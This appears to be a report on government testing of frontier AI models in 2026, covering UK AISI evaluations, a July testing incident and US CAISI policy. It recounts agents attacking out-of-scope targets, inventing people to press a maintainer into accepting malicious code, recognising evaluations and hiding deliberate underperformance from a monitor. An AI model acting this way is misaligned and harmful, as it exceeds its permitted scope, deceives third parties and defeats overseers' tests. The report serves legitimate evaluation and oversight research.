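A single success in ten attempts shows that the model can do the task, because nobody gets through 32 connected steps by luck. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a success a lower bound on what the system can do. But a model with a true success rate of 25 per cent would still fail all ten attempts about 6 per cent of the time, and a tester might then wrongly conclude that it could not do the task.

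The exact rate may not matter much to someone defending a network, because an attacker can try again. Even at a true rate of 7 per cent, ten independent attempts have about an even chance of at least one success, as long as nobody notices the failures. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that runs a test until the results are precise enough.

All ten attempts took place on the same simulated network, so the interval describes Mythos Preview's performance only on that network. More attempts would narrow the interval but would not show how the model would perform on other networks, such as a hospital's or a bank's.

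Some people doubted that the results mattered much in practice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* records the argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast. But one would also expect no catastrophe if the model is dangerous and its safeguards work, or if attackers have not yet learned to use it well.

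### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI's testing caused a security incident. AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, not assessing a new model before release. It ran seven models on the networks, 122 times in total. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped all the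 runs within an hour. It has found no resulting real-world harm, but it conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions affected nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. A confidence interval that treated each run as a separate trial would be wrong, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the actions also belonged to a single long effort.

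AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, so they did not escape from the institute's systems. OpenAI (2026) explains that the instructions named the networks to attack and listed several systems as off limits, but did not specify which uses of the internet were allowed. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

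According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI argued in its technical report that the need for clearer instructions "was not clear in advance", partly because of how developers had trained the models. This defence is not very convincing, because on 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI had published a study in which every model tried to cheat on at least some of its cyber tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the study defined cheating as any forbidden or out-of-scope action that served the task, and that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it in 12.6 per cent of tests. AISI did admit that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

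Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation, the private firm Irregular, disclosed similar cases on the day AISI published its account. In one, a configuration error had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose name happened to match that of the fictional target.

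AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. It also planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems. By 1 October it had changed the security of its evaluations but acknowledged that some work remained. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. AISI hopes to keep most of its tests' realism by controlling which parts of the internet an agent can reach.

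### Testing GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

AISI built on this experience in its next major pre-release assessment, of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which launched on 3 September 2026. The institute designed a test around supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target through software that the target takes from someone else. It gave Astra a difficult cyber security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident, to see whether Astra would attack software projects outside the exercise. This time the whole environment was simulated, with other language models playing every website, tool and person that Astra dealt with.

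With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked to in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an article on the results AISI published on 28 September.

OpenAI's system card reports different figures from the same evaluation. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention whether internet use was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 per cent and the 29.2 per cent may reflect different versions of the scenario or different ways of counting, and they are not interchangeable. Chance matters much less with about 500 runs than it did with ten, and the 95 per cent interval around the 12 per cent figure is about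 9 to 15 per cent.

The drop from 60 to 2 shows that it helps to state the limits of the task explicitly when using such an agent. Instructions are not a complete safeguard, though. In a group of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra's reasoning always mentioned the scope of the exercise, but Astra still often went beyond it. It also often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

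OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra behaved worse than Sol in AISI's simulations. One of OpenAI's own tests covered a similar subject. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test system, which they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of cases, while Astra never did.

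Both results may be correct. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the effect may have extended to a planted shortcut but not to software projects on the internet. OpenAI cautioned that its result was limited evidence about other tasks. The disagreement is a good argument for outside testing, because a reader with only the company's test would have concluded that Astra was the safer model in this kind of situation.

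In its reasoning, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that it is in a simulation, AISI's result is much weaker evidence about what it would do on the live internet. AISI could not yet tell how much this mattered and was running further experiments. It also noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they acted.

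A model that recognises a test can look better or worse as a result. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high effort setting and in 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw over a few days substantial evidence in either direction. In April, AISI had found that an agent inside one of its test environments could identify the institute by name and infer who was operating it.

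A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The experiment does not show that Astra would hide its abilities unprompted, but it weakens any argument that a model must be harmless because it failed a test.

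AISI's own measurements are consistent with this. Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also solved much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, although it may have seen some of the problems in training. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor. AISI neither tested nor made any claim about whether Astra does so.

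Customers get Astra with OpenAI's classifiers on and with a further system that monitors the model whenever it uses tools, and few will give it a nearly impossible hacking exercise. So the 29.2 per cent is not the chance that a ChatGPT customer's agent will attack a stranger's software. The figure is more relevant to people who work with the model under looser controls, such as testers and OpenAI's researchers, and to anyone who wants to know how much depends on the safeguards. AISI's other main finding was that Astra did not sabotage AI safety research in any of the unprompted tests.

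### What developers do with the findings

After the runs, the testers report to the developer, and the public sees little of that exchange. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview do not mention whether Anthropic read a draft or could ask for changes. Anthropic published its own system card, with a chapter on cyber security and a section on external testing of the model's autonomy. OpenAI included AISI's main findings and their limitations in Astra's system card on the day of release, and AISI published a separate post 25 days later.

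The best-documented fixes date from 2025. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI reports that the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the customer. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of being told. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, rather than blocking only that attack.

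These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to publicise faults they did not fix. Still, the accounts are specific enough to show that testing can improve a product. The improvement may not last. In February 2026 AISI presented an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems. Developers can at least keep old faults from returning by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, as OpenAI does on each new model, including Astra.

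Faults in safeguards are easier to act on than a finding about a model's general behaviour. A developer can block a jailbreak and then try it again, but there is no agreed level of misbehaviour at which a model fails. OpenAI sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its warning level on a set of 322 questions about problems in virology experiments was 31 per cent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored about 56 per cent. A model that exceeds a threshold needs stronger safeguards, but OpenAI may still release it.

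OpenAI's own investigation also put Astra at "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its internal rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the safeguards had to cover two dangers, malicious people using the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. AISI's test concerned the second danger and recorded 60 attacks in 499 runs, but there was no standard to compare that result against. OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient and released the model.

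## United States: testing agreements with developers and the framework of 2026

Like the British institute, the American centre tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release, but its position inside government is weaker. The Commerce Department created it without an act of Congress, and the Trump administration has since renamed it twice and changed its tasks. In 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its own assessments, while the White House put security agencies in charge of a new testing framework.

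### From safety institute to standards centre

The centre goes back to the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Biden required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). He also told the Commerce Department to work on testing methods and guidelines. To do that work, the department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and the institute soon formed a consortium with companies, universities and civil society groups.

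The institute announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. Within four months, the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with Britain.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. The duty to share test results ended with the order, but the institute and its voluntary agreements remained. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to focus on demonstrable risks, above all in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons. He also told it to compare American and foreign models and to look for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones. Britain had made a similar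 shift towards security four months earlier.

Lutnick also gave the centre a task that the British institute does not have: representing American interests abroad against foreign regulation that he considered burdensome. This fits badly with testing, because the centre's counterparts in the international network may find it harder to share methods with an agency that also argues against their rules. One of those counterparts, the EU AI Office, enforces the kind of law that Lutnick had in mind.

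The AI Action Plan of July 2025, a White House strategy on which officials had invited public comments, kept the centre's original task of testing new models and added work related to competition with China. The centre was to work with developers to evaluate their frontier models for national security risks. It was also to assess the dangers of using rival countries' AI in important American systems, and to study whether Chinese models censor answers or follow the Communist Party's line.

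### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The centre now had agreements with five developers, including the makers of most of the leading American models.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines agreements that let the centre examine models before release, reassess them afterwards and do research with the developers. Developers "frequently" hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which the centre needs for any test that contains weapons secrets.

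Experts from other parts of government can take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the centre convenes. When the institute set it up in November 2024, the members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories and the National Security Agency. Security agencies could therefore influence the tests well before the arguments of 2026, although a civilian agency was in charge.

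By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were not yet public. This figure is not directly comparable with the British institute's count of over 30 models in late 2025, because one model can undergo several evaluations.

NIST did not announce the most important terms of the agreements. It did not specify which models a developer must offer, how long before release testers get them, or how many days testers have. It also did not say who decides whether to publish a result, whether a developer can demand changes to a report, which agencies see the findings, or what happens if a developer withdraws or releases a model despite a serious finding. NIST praised the agreements' flexibility, which may help testers keep up with new models but could also mean that the companies have made few firm commitments.

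According to the announcement, Lutnick had made the centre industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. The order on testing frontier models that Trump signed four weeks later did not name the centre.

### A public evaluation: DeepSeek V4 Pro

Few of the centre's evaluations are public. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, was one of the last to appear before the halt in June. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, so the centre could run V4 Pro on cloud hardware without an agreement with the company.

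The testers used nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) in five fields. They committed to these in advance, so they could not pick the tests on which V4 Pro did badly. Two of the nine were not public. A model may have seen public tasks during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. To check that they had set up V4 Pro properly, the testers reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science benchmark.

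These results cover seven of the nine benchmarks. The other two are mathematics contests on which all four models scored above 90 per cent.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
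| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

V4 Pro is close to the best American models in the last four rows and far behind in the first three. In its own report, DeepSeek relied on benchmarks where V4 Pro did well, and suggested that it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. The centre concluded that V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

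The centre combined many scores into one using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The centre estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, then rescaled the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task.

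On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12 times those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

The eight-month figure depends partly on how the centre weighted its tests. It gave each of the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as three mathematics contests together. V4 Pro did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 and almost as well as GPT-5.5 in mathematics, so a different weighting would have produced a different lag. The cyber score is an estimate, because the testers ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 tasks. However, the centre published its formula, weights and error margins, so critics can challenge the result.

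CAISI, which has orders to follow the race with China and might be suspected of talking down Chinese models, also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour. V4 Pro cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model most comparable in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. An earlier report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, had judged DeepSeek's models behind on cost, performance and security.

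The V4 Pro report covers the model's ability and price but does not evaluate its safeguards. This makes it more useful for assessing China's progress than for finding out whether V4 Pro would help a criminal.

According to NIST, the centre also agreed that spring to do research with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, and to help the federal government's procurement agency test AI before purchase. It published a study of how organisations monitor AI systems already in use.

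### Two directors and a cancelled signing

In April, a month before the agreements, a former Anthropic researcher became the centre's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, attributes this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, one of the companies the centre tests, citing the view of some officials. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

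Meanwhile the White House was preparing an executive order on frontier models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that spring how well a model could carry out a cyber attack, and the administration's hands-off policy had become harder to defend. While officials completed the order, they told the centre to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but NIST had also emailed the text.

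Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). CGTN reports that White House staff had believed that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, supported the draft.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, without a ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable changes from the May draft. The signed version lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, down from 90 in the draft, though some people in industry had wanted 14. It also adds the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

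### The executive order of June 2026

Much of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of computer systems. Trump told the Treasury to work with industry to form a "clearinghouse" that finds weaknesses in software, confirms them and coordinates repairs. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

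In Section 3, which covers testing, Trump told the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, its cyber security agency) to set up a process within 60 days. They had to consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, which is the closest the order comes to mentioning the centre.

The three departments had to produce two things. One was a secret set of tests of a model's hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold. The other was a voluntary framework, which would work roughly as follows:

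1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, with protection for trade secrets.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

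The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that grants two days still complies with the order. This period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order could therefore give defenders a useful head start even if the government's own testing is short.

Trump ruled out any compulsory licence or advance permission for new models. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines. Tech Policy Press points out that both the May draft and the signed order forbid such requirements.

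The order covers fewer dangers than the centre's mandate. A model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. Because the tests are secret, a developer also cannot work out for itself whether its model is above the threshold. It has to ask, and the departments need only share their assessments "as appropriate".

### The halt to publication

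About a week after the signing, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The centre continued to test models internally and work with other agencies. A national security memorandum from the same month mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the centre.

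Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had told a new group to do what the centre was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Wall Street Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI policy and that the entire administration was working closely together.

The halt was supposed to last while the government implemented the order. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research. There had been at least one exception, the July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, done jointly with Britain.

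While the centre published reports, outsiders could compare a developer's claims with a government measurement, as they could with V4 Pro. Developers may still learn what the centre finds and correct their models, but customers, researchers and most lawmakers now have to rely on the companies' own accounts or on the British institute.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the departments had finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August, and the news became public on 3 August. Trump had told the departments to design the framework with AI developers, but Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing that day. People expected the framework to resemble existing evaluations.

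Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the framework's tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News asked about it.

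There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a published test soon ends up in training data and a published list of weaknesses helps attackers. But the government could publish the rules for taking part, including how long it keeps a model, who can see it and what happens after a bad result, without revealing anything about hacking. Semafor also pointed out that developers the White House did not brief would have to decide whether to join a programme whose rules they could not read.

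### The White House Accord

During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and in September several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. Trump dismissed such fears, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the two-page document's other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

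Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

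The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. None of its four layers gives the American centre a task. Microsoft, which had signed an agreement with the centre in May, did not sign the accord.

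Unlike the centre, an external auditor could spend months inside a company examining its internal controls, whereas a pre-deployment assessment may last only days. But a company chooses and pays its auditor. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation firms, though the Associated Press (AP) points out that the companies can limit these firms' access or do without them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, told the AP that he no longer saw what role government testing would have if companies set up their own evaluations and hired their own evaluators.

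On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and announce how it will monitor its models. The companies are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The first auditors are therefore due a month before the standards.

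### A third name and a new line to the White House

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. By the next day, NIST had changed the title of its general web page on AI to *Super intelligence* (2017). The centre received its present name, which ends in "Super Intelligence", that autumn. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the centre's name does not have that meaning, and the centre still deals with ordinary frontier models.

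On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. No member is from NIST or the Commerce Department. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

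On 8 November the Associated Press published its account of the centre's informal reporting to a White House office. Its two sources, both former officials, spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against people still working at the centre. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up the new force and had commissioned his council of science and technology advisers, on which Sacks now sits, to write a report on risks.

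The evidence for the informal reporting line is thin: it comes from two anonymous people who no longer work in the government. Their account fits other reporting that White House officials had already removed a director, taken down an announcement and halted publication. An informal line is also harder to check than a formal one, because Congress can demand the documents that set up a new chain of command, while a request to keep an office informed may leave no document.

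### Who should lead the testing

The June order was a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who both wanted security to count for more in the evaluation of models. Their case is stronger now that models can break into networks. The NSA knows attack methods that a civilian agency does not, and it can warn the operators of a power grid without telling everyone else. But the centre already had access to that knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce and could test in classified settings, which weakens the case. Putting the NSA in charge adds authority and speed in cyber matters, but it does little for biology or chemistry and makes publication less likely.

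Sacks and other advisers warned that an overzealous testing process would slow releases and hinder innovation, whoever oversaw it. In May Sacks called "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation. If the American lead is eight months, as the centre estimates, a delay of 90 days would use up more than a third of it, and one of 30 days about an eighth. This assumes that the developer stops and waits for the test. A government test may cause no delay if it runs alongside the company's own checks, which take time anyway.

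Among developers, OpenAI has argued most openly for keeping the centre. Its policy blueprint, published in June, called for giving the centre more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that the centre was capable of sophisticated testing and had good relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since 2024 and know what to expect. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would declare a model risky and delay its release. Developers and the public both benefit from competent testers, but a company may also prefer the centre because it has never been able to stop a release.

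Critics worry that the White House's role could affect the test results. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful systems. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected to treating model safety as a matter of national security and executive secrecy, which he thinks pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The critics have not pointed to any case of officials changing a finding, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside it could tell if they had.

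Other observers hope that being closer to Trump will bring the centre prominence and money. More money would help because the centre has to test models from five American developers, follow China's progress and write guidance on about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Prominence would help too, since other agencies may be more willing to cooperate with an office that the president's staff consult. But by November the centre had neither a larger budget nor a permanent director, and it had so far lost much of its public role because of its closer ties to the White House.

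### Congress and the centre's legal basis

Most of these reversals were possible because the centre's mandate is set by a president or a secretary. In 2024, Congress considered two bills that would have written the institute into law, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Committees approved both bills, but neither passed.

In June 2026, members of both parties released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. States including New York and California have passed their own laws on frontier models, so developers that want one set of national rules have a reason to support a federal statute. The bill's supporters could also use it to secure the centre's future.

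A statute could give the centre a director with a fixed term, its own budget and a duty to publish its assessments, except for secrets. A White House official could then no longer stop publication with an instruction. The statute would not have to give the centre power over developers, who could still refuse to hand over a model. Congress would have to decide separately whether access should remain voluntary.

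## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

Many of the models the British institute wants to test belong to American companies. On 1 September 2026 one of these, Anthropic, released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Later that month, unnamed officials said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. In October a British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models, but neither government has explained what, if anything, they agreed.

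### A release for American organisations only

In June, the US government had already temporarily barred foreign nationals, including those working for American AI companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after officials learned of a jailbreak. Security.NL's *Kamervragen over wereldwijd uitschakelen van AI-modellen Fable en Mythos* reports that Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all its customers. The company kept them off the world market for several weeks. In August, the Financial Times reported that the British Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

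Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cyber security. It released the model with relaxed safeguards to approved partners only. In its announcement, Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the US government to widen access "as quickly as possible". According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

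The only known account of the reaction inside the British government comes from an anonymous government source. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, relaying the Financial Times, quotes the source as saying that national security officials feared the start of a trend. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but they had no confirmation.

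Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote in September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes him as saying that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

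De Zoete seems to argue that missing one model matters less if the institute sees others that are about as capable. That is reasonable for tracking how fast the technology is advancing, but less so for judging a particular model. Mythos 5 accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions in the institute's July incident, so the institute had a particular reason to examine that model's successor, and it could not infer the successor's behaviour from a test of Astra.

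### The request from the White House

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until after a US review. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, had helped to halt the American centre's publications in June. According to CNA, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the official as saying that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

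A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, in an article that Business Standard carried. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The request probably happened, since anonymous officials from both governments describe it, but no official is known to have confirmed it under their own name.

It is less clear which models the request covered. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can presumably use it like any other customer. But it then lacks what only the developer can provide, such as a version with the filters switched off, and its findings come too late to improve the model before release.

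The report was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had just met Donald Trump in New York and was promoting the institute there as a leader in international AI safety. British officials played down the damage and insisted that the two countries were working closely together.

### What changed in October

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in his 12 October speech setting out the security package that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini is Google's model, but Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not give a full list, so his statement does not establish that the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or any other model it had been waiting for.

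Infosecurity Magazine wrote that testing had "resumed" after the Trump administration blocked access for all testers outside the United States. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access on such a scale. When reporters asked Narayan about it, he spoke of a long-standing relationship with the United States built on trust. According to The Indian Express, he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models because of "the conversations we've had". But he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

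He mentioned no basis for access other than conversations. Neither government has published a text, a list of models, a maximum waiting time or a promise about the next release. The day after the speech, Byrne's committee asked Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, whether the whole system was voluntary. She said it was for the moment, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports.

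By early December no other refusal had been publicly reported. This is only weak evidence that access has continued, because the public learned from a newspaper, about a week after the release, that the institute had missed Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) offers a small sign of continued cooperation. It describes a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic over why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. They could hardly disagree about this unless both had results for some newer models, but those models may not include Mythos 5.1, and the tests may have happened after release.

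### The American reason and the British reason

The American official's reason was that the United States should secure its own systems before partners receive a new model. This argument has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them, and each additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak or an accident. The institute's own July incident would have supported the argument, although the official's published remarks do not mention it.

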